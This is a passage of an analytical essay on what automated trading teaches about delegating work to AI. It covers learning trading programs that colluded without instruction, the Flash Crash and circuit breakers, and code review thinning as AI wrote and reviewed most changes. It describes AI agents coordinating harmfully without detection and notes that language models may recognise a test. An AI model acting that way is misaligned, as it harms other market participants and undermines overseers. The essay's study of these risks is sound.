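Findings about Q-learning may not apply to agents of this kind. In an interview published by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025), researchers who had studied both types thought the two would probably react differently to the same market rule.

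### From the laboratory to the exchange

People may behave differently in a laboratory than they do with their own money at stake. Goldstein argues that this is unlikely to be a concern with AI agents because they don't know whether they are in a laboratory or a market. He therefore considers the results "quite credible" as a guide to real financial markets.

He is right about Q-learning programs, which can't change their behaviour because someone is observing them. The argument is weaker for language models, some of which may recognise a test. More importantly, it answers only one of the doubts about whether results hold outside the laboratory. A program's behaviour comes from the market in which it learned, so a simulation is informative only if it resembles the real market in the ways that affect what programs learn. In the collusion study, for example, the programs reached different strategies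 depending on the amount of noise, and lost the price-trigger strategy when they couldn't see the last price.

*AI-Powered Trading* is more modest than Goldstein's later article. It calls itself a "proof of concept" and says that future work should use realistic markets based on data. Several of its simplifications could matter:

- The speculators know exactly what each contract will pay. Real traders have only estimates, and their estimates differ.
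- Each contract lasts for one period and then pays out, so the programs get immediate and unambiguous feedback on every trade.
- There are only two speculators in the main experiments, and both start learning at the same time.
- Training took between 20 million and 50 billion periods, and ended only when the programs' strategies had stayed the same for a million periods in a row.

Even at one period a second, 20 million periods would take more than three years of trading days, and 50 billion would take about 8,500 years. But a computer cluster can complete all 1,000 runs of an experiment in about six hours, and Dou and colleagues point out that hedge funds often train such software in simulated markets before using it. Simulation answers the objection about time, but the two programs in the study learned against each other, while a firm training its software in private has to guess how its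 rivals' software behaves. It is an open question whether programs trained separately would still cooperate when they met on an exchange.

Yang (2025), in slides on *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, notes that the study describes behaviour once learning has stabilised. Learning agents in a real market might never reach that point, because firms change their software, new competitors arrive and exchanges rewrite their rules.

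The small number of speculators is less of a weakness than it looks. Dou and colleagues tried up to nine and found that the collusion index generally fell as the number rose. But the index can again mislead, because by their formulas a perfect cartel of nine would earn almost 2.8 times as much as nine competitors. If nine programs closed only a tenth of that gap, each would earn about 18 per cent more than under competition. That is a larger percentage gain than the two programs made, although other investors would lose less in total than they did with two. A few firms also dominate some parts of real markets, such as the London speed races.

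Collusion persisted when the researchers changed the programs' learning settings and when the market maker also used Q-learning. Giving the programs more information, such as a longer price history, strengthened collusion through price triggers.

Other economists doubt that results like these show collusion. Dou and colleagues cite several studies in which programs earned high profits without punishing each other, including Xavier Lambin's *Less than Meets the Eye* (2024), which attributes "seeming collusion" to programs experimenting at the same time. Dou and colleagues reply that most of this work uses programs with limited abilities, but they concede that some researchers wouldn't count the overcautious programs as colluding.

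Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion", which he takes to mean secret agreement. He counts 322 uses of the word and its variants in a paper that denies any agreement, communication or intent. Dou and colleagues define collusion by behaviour: the traders earn more than they would under competition, and each could briefly gain at the others' expense by deviating. Brown's objection is fairly convincing for the overcautious programs, which ignore each other, but less so for the price-trigger programs, because their extra profit disappears when they can't detect each other's trades.

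A different kind of learning software can reduce its owners' profits. In the market studied in *Deep Learning to Trade* (2025), each program's trades distorted the returns from which the others were learning, so all of them learned less well and their profits fell. The paper urges caution about extending results from one program to a market full of them. Liquidity and price accuracy fell here too. The two studies therefore differ on whether the owners benefit, but both suggest that other traders may be worse off.

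These results don't show that software behaves worse than people would. The collusion study had no human traders for comparison, and it cites evidence that human dealers on Nasdaq kept spreads wide in the early 1990s by avoiding certain prices. In his slides for the ECB, Goldstein reports that in early theoretical work, humans have an advantage over learning software in many cases. He thinks people will stay in the market because they have sources of information that algorithms lack.

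The collusion study provides strong evidence that profit-seeking programs can learn to coordinate without being instructed to, but little evidence of how often this happens on real exchanges.

### A profit that no principal planned

If two real firms used programs like these, their owners would collect a cartel's profit without having chosen to hold back or knowing there was anything to agree on. In a traditional cartel, people have to meet, agree and trust each other, and they risk prosecution.

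The collusion study supports the early-case reading in a way that the reconstructed market failures do not. Its programs do what each owner wants, which is to make money, and together they produce a market-wide arrangement that no person proposed. Knight's router, by contrast, did what nobody wanted, and Knight lost money. The harm also arises differently than in the speed race, where competition forces firms to spend what they take from investors. Learning programs could instead weaken competition and let their owners keep the proceeds.

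The tool reading still fits the owners, who keep the profits and can switch the programs off. Other investors lose money, perhaps including the nurse's pension scheme, so the transfer is from some people to others. But the nurse also loses some influence, because she and her trustees can't object to an arrangement that nobody knows about.

A firm would have little reason to look for collusion. If its program earned 10 per cent more than expected, managers would probably be pleased, and if they investigated, they would find a program that traded cautiously. Dou and colleagues could recognise collusion because they knew what competitors would have earned, had access to both programs and could disturb the market to see what happened. No single firm on a real exchange has all of these advantages.

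People could still change the outcome if they discovered it. In the simulation, removing one piece of information ended the price-trigger strategy. An owner who did the same would give up profit, so a regulator might have to require it of every firm. But Dou and colleagues warn that restricting what programs can remember may worsen the learning bias, and the programs would then keep holding back for a different reason.

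## Which lessons carry over to wider delegation to AI

A securities regulator can impose a rule on every trading firm at once because it knows which firms trade and can demand their records. Software companies, boards of directors and government offices are also handing work to AI, but few of them answer to an authority with comparable knowledge and power.

Some people conclude from algorithmic trading that competition will remove humans from many other decisions, as it did from trading decisions. Others conclude that other automated systems can have owners, rules and working off-switches, because automated markets still do. The first conclusion holds only where similar pressures exist, and the second only where similar safeguards do. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, warn of an "analogy trap", in which policymakers treat AI as a familiar kind of product,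 platform or infrastructure and end up with contradictory rules. They think some advanced AI systems are no longer only instruments. Most trading software is still only an instrument, so it is a poor guide to systems that are more than that.

### Earlier uses of the comparison

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew three lessons from the Flash Crash of 2010. Simple programs can interact in complicated ways that nobody expects. Competent people can base a program's instructions on a normally sound assumption, such as that high volume means plenty of willing buyers, and the program will keep following those instructions after the assumption fails. Automation also helped end the crash, because people had programmed a pause for events too fast for them to handle.

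Bostrom called the episode a digression because the programs weren't particularly intelligent and the threat was "fundamentally different" from the one his book was about. The difference matters because the pause worked on programs that couldn't anticipate or avoid it, and a more capable system might be able to do both. His other two lessons don't depend on how intelligent the software is, so they apply more widely.

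*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) calls the crash a historical precedent for gradual loss of control, because firms automated over years and the market then collapsed in minutes. It also acknowledges that nobody lost their life or autonomy. The crash is therefore a precedent only for a sudden accident after a slow build-up. Most prices recovered the same afternoon, whereas gradual disempowerment would last.

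Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons, has compared high-frequency trading to war. A review of his book *Army of None* in AI and Faith explains that he chose the comparison because both involve fast, adversarial interactions in an uncontrolled environment. *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), published by CNAS, the think tank where he works, warns of a "flash war", in which autonomous weapons escalate a conflict the way trading programs have driven down prices. War has no equivalent of the circuit breakers that halt trading in markets. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre said that commanders might be like coaches on the sidelines, able to change the general guidance but not to intervene in time. He feared that a country whose machines made bad decisions quickly could still force its rivals to speed up.

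The competitive pressure is less direct in war than in trading, because a military can't be sure what works until it fights, as Scharre points out. Fear of falling behind could still push a military to adopt AI, just as evidence that it works would. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania suggests that military AI could have circuit breakers too. An exchange's pause works because it stops everyone at once. A country could build circuit breakers into its own systems, but it would be exposed if it paused alone, so enemies would have to agree on the rule beforehand.

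Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, is more optimistic. He describes trading controls as layers of institutions, drawing on Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries. Firms have internal limits, exchanges have circuit breakers, and regulators supervise both. Some layers act within milliseconds and others over months, and Harré writes that this structure ensures a failure in one layer can be contained.

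His sources don't support all of this. He reports that firms with transparent internal oversight have fewer flash crashes, but the sentence he quotes, from a 2012 law-journal note, only proposes stricter oversight of the largest HFT firms and gives no data. Flash crashes happen to markets, so it also isn't clear how anyone would count them by firm. He describes circuit breakers as "graduated sanctions", citing a 2004 survey. But in his own worked example, a graduated sanction grows each time the same player offends, whereas a circuit breaker stops everybody, including those who did nothing wrong. For the claim about containing failures, he cites Budish and colleagues' article on the speed race, which is a different problem.

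Regulators did add to the layers after major disruptions, as Harré says. But in 2010 the pause in futures trading didn't stop individual shares from collapsing, and Min and Borch call crashes between firms' algorithms "an ever-imminent problem" for automated markets.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best general case that people can keep control of AI without approving its every action. They argue that if a person has to review everything an AI system does, either the reviewer starts approving things without checking them or the firm loses to a less careful competitor. They recommend audits, monitoring, restricted access, automatic stops and actions that people can reverse. They also expect well-controlled AI to do better in the market, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth using.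 They give the example of Cruise, a self-driving car company that had a worse safety record than Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind.

Trading firms already work much as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Their argument about markets is weaker because it requires the firm that causes a harm to pay for it. Knight Capital paid for its faulty router, but in the Flash Crash much of the loss fell on people who had no part in causing it. Narayanan and Kapoor see a similar problem in social media, where it is hard to trace a harm to one company's algorithm. They leave military AI out of their analysis.

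Other critics question whether AI is a "normal" technology. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens argues that slow adoption doesn't make AI continuous with earlier inventions. Trading gives this some support, since it took decades to automate and still produced a new kind of crash, one that begins and ends before anyone can diagnose it. A forum post, *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, discusses an interview in which Narayanan described a future where chief executives could leave most big decisions to AI. Audits could show whether the AI followed its instructions, but they would be less useful if the chief executive also relied on it to choose those instructions.

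### The features that made trading governable

Seven features helped people govern automated trading. The table compares them with three kinds of work that organisations are starting to delegate to AI.

| Feature | Trading | Software engineering | Company management | Public administration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable goal | Yes: profit, or a benchmark price | Partly: tests show whether code works today | Partly: profit, often years later | Rarely: aims conflict |
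| Complete records | Yes, for orders | Mostly, for changes to code | Partly: much happens in conversation | Partly: files exist, but reasons may be thin |
| Limits on capital | Yes | Weak: harm doesn't depend on money spent | Partly: budgets | Weak: a cheap decision can ruin someone |
| Few venues | Yes | No | No | Often: one agency runs the system |
| Reversible actions | Some trades | Usually for code, not for leaked data | Rarely | Partly, on appeal |
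| Existing regulator | Yes | Only in some industries | Partly: company law | Yes: courts, auditors and legislatures |
| Owners lose money when software fails | Yes, on their own trades | Partly: customers also lose | Yes, but often late | No: the public pays |

Even trading only partly has these features. Profit is easy to measure, but Hall warned that what is profitable for a trading agent may not be good for the public. Exchanges don't always cancel trades after a crash.

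Limits on capital may be the most valuable safeguard, because they work even when nobody understands the strategy. A July 2026 opinion piece on Advisor Perspectives recommends limits on borrowing, which would reduce the positions AI agents can build up and help the financial system survive accidents of any kind. A firm that lets a program hold at most €1 million of shares, bought without borrowing, can't lose more than €1 million on them. Few other activities have such a simple limit on losses. An AI agent with the wrong permissions could delete a company's customer database while spending almost nothing, so engineers have to restrict what it can access as well as what it can spend.

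In other respects, software engineering is the closest match. Engineers keep a history of every change and can usually restore an earlier version. But a company also needs to track how an agent's work is used. Columbia Engineering's *Imagine Everything That Could Go Wrong* recommends recording what changed, when, which agent changed it and who relied on the result next. An exchange records part of this chain automatically, because every trade has a buyer and a seller on record. In a company, one agent's mistaken sales forecast might end up in a budget, a hiring plan and a loan application without anyone noting the connection. And once other people have copied and installed a program, no equivalent of an exchange can halt it everywhere.

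Company management and trading both aim at profit, but a trading firm gets thousands of results a day, while a company may open one factory in ten years and never find out whether another site would have done better. It is also harder to tell who made a decision in a company. The CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, notes that investment firms have tied accountability to identifiable decision points, where someone can ask who approved a trade and why. If an AI agent chooses which options a company's board sees and prepares the figures for each, the minutes will still record the board's vote, even though the agent may have largely determined the result.

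Harré describes an Amazon scheduling algorithm that reportedly complied with company policy while giving workers consecutive shifts less than eight hours apart. He says Amazon abandoned it after absences, accidents and protests. He cites a news story whose headline is about tracking and firing warehouse workers, so the details need better support. If the details are right, the people who had to work the shifts brought about the correction, which would have been harder if software had been doing their jobs too.

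Public administration has strong oversight but a poorly defined goal. A benefits office should be quick, accurate and humane, but improving one of these can make another worse. An applicant who gets a wrong decision can't take her claim to a competing office, and the agency doesn't lose money from the mistake as Knight did. A successful appeal can restore her payments, but only after she has spent months without them.

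Putting an official in charge of each decision may not help much. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which Green and Chen (2019) gave members of the public, rather than judges, files on defendants awaiting trial, with or without an algorithm's risk score. The participants were poor at telling how accurate the score was. *Data Governance* also warns that approval turns into rubber-stamping when there are too many decisions. It recommends requiring individual approval only for decisions that are high-value or affect vulnerable people, and monitoring the rest. This is a sensible compromise if the software doesn't also decide who counts as vulnerable.

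### A company that doubled its code output

Software engineering also has the best data on what happens to human review when AI produces more work. Engineers submit changes to a program as "pull requests", which colleagues normally review before they become part of the main code. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told staff to use AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

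The company reached its target in ten months. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90 per cent of them as written by AI. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces. He and his colleagues can't attribute the whole increase to AI, because developers chose when to adopt it. Their preferred estimate is that AI made a developer about 1.5 times as productive by this measure.

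The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share that got any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. To show how much the totals changed, this table uses these percentages to estimate the numbers for every 100 pull requests in early 2025.

| What happened to the pull request | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
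|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

The number of pull requests that people commented on grew only in proportion to the number of reviewers, and the typical reviewer still commented on about three a month. Nearly all the extra work was approved without comment or went through with no human review, while the share of pull requests that received an AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

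Review did become a bottleneck. Pull requests written by AI took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to completion than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. The company then eased the bottleneck by letting more work bypass human reviewers, including through automatic approval.

Something similar happened in trading, where people had long since stopped approving orders but still had to approve updates to the algorithms. A pull request is most like one of these updates, because it changes a program that may then act millions of times. European law requires trading firms to keep the kind of check that the software company relaxed. *Nine Challenges in Modern Algorithmic Trading and Controls* (2021) described checking these frequent changes as "highly burdensome" and suggested that software could replace some of the human approvers. The trade-press article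 *Keeping the robots honest* reported a shortage of people to monitor trading algorithms.

He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures can miss serious faults, such as Knight's untested router change, which caused no trouble for seven years. A study that ends ten months after a company changes its methods can't rule out such faults.

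The company was also unusually keen on AI and set no limit on what developers could spend on it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and reports less dramatic results. People reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the rate for those with traces was typically about eight percentage points lower. That gap disappears when the comparison is weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive users account for much of it. Among contributors the study calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent. Comments per thousand lines of code fell for every kind of pull request, including those without traces of AI.

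These findings weaken one of Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons for optimism, which is that human slowness matters in only a few jobs because most don't need very fast reactions. A code reviewer doesn't need millisecond reactions but can still fall behind when the workload triples. The pressure in this case came from a manager's target, not from rivals exploiting slow reviewers.

### Lessons that transfer well

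The lesson that carries over best is that humans gradually stop approving individual actions. This happened in trading because of speed and at the software company because of volume, so it doesn't depend on one unusual feature of markets. People in other industries expect it too. In the interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), almost all participants agreed that a human in the loop is the current default, and many expected people to move to supervising by exception. One participant, discussing the energy industry, wanted to build confidence in a system and then "incrementally release the human".

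The process isn't inevitable. Another participant worked on defence surveillance in a country where the law requires a human to be responsible for lethal decisions. That law rules out looser supervision however good the technology gets. Some hedge funds have also rejected profitable models they couldn't explain. Both exceptions depended on someone having the power to accept slower or less profitable work.

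When people stop approving each action, they can still exercise control through limits, logs and liability. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes similar controls for future economies of AI agents, with activity logs, reputation scores and automatic halts built into the markets where agents deal with each other.

But these controls don't come with the technology, even in finance. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) examined 15 academic designs for trading systems based on language models. None could halt trading without first consulting the model, and no published code enforced a position limit or a stop on losses outside the model. These are academic prototypes, and a broker would have to add checks before sending their orders to a US exchange. But they show that people can build a capable agent without safeguards that trading firms learned to use through expensive failures.

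### Lessons that transfer in part

Automatic halts are harder to use outside trading. A short pause does little harm in a market, but a halt at a benefits office would delay payments that people need for food. Organisations can use halts more safely if they keep staff who can take over the work, but automation makes it tempting to dismiss those staff.

Liability works for wider delegation to AI where one organisation's system causes an identifiable harm but, as in trading, it is much weaker where several systems cause harm together. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) points out that agents can coordinate harmfully without anyone's instruction, and that neither software that checks for rule-breaking nor a review of people's intentions will detect this coordination. For example, if several landlords' AI agents learned not to undercut each other on rents, tenants would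 pay more, but a court might find no agreement between the landlords.

The Flash Crash is also only partial evidence about the danger of many organisations relying on the same AI model. Lawfare uses it to argue that a few similar models could turn a slight market fall into a collapse. But the programs in 2010 came from many separate firms, so the crash doesn't show how copies of one model would behave.

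### Lessons that fail

Fast recovery is probably specific to markets. Share prices rebounded in 2010 because investors had their own estimates of what companies were worth and bought when prices looked far too low. An organisation that no longer understands its own software, or a ministry that has lost the officials who could assess a claim, has no outsiders ready to correct its mistakes within minutes. It might need years to train new experts.

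The reassurance that owners keep the proceeds also fails in public administration. Shareholders can profit from a firm without seeing its decisions, but citizens have no such financial stake in a tax office. Their influence over it depends on elections, courts and officials who can explain and change what it does. If those officials can no longer follow its decisions, citizens lose influence and get no financial return in exchange.

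We also can't conclude from trading that machines must take over wherever they outperform people, because being slow harms few other organisations as quickly as it harms a market maker. A slow school or court may lose nothing to a faster one. Delegation there depends more on budgets, targets and political choices, which people can debate in advance.

### The objection that trading is too narrow

One objection to all these comparisons is that trading is too small a part of life to show people losing power. People still supply the capital, receive the returns and decide what the money is for. On this view, software took over a chore, much as calculators took over long division, and people lost no power in either case.

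The objection is right about ownership. Nothing in the history of automated trading shows wealth passing from people as a group to machines. The objection is less convincing about influence, since the nurse receives a return but has almost no say in how others earn it. Still, she never had much say when people did the trading, so this is a small loss at most.

Trading arguably stayed governable because its automation was narrow. People still wrote the rules for halts, reconstructed the crashes, brought the court cases and decided what firms owed. Wider delegation could hand much of that work to AI too. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI already wrote most of the changes and reviewed most of them, and Britain's FCA is exploring AI agents for its own market monitoring. If the systems that check the work miss the same kinds of errors as the systems that do it, an error can pass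 both, and fewer people will have the experience to notice.

Evidence from trading can't confirm this reply, because no market has ever operated without human institutions around it. But this gap also weakens the optimists' case. Automated markets show only what happens when people delegate a task and still supervise it themselves, so they give little reason to expect that delegating the supervision as well would be safe.
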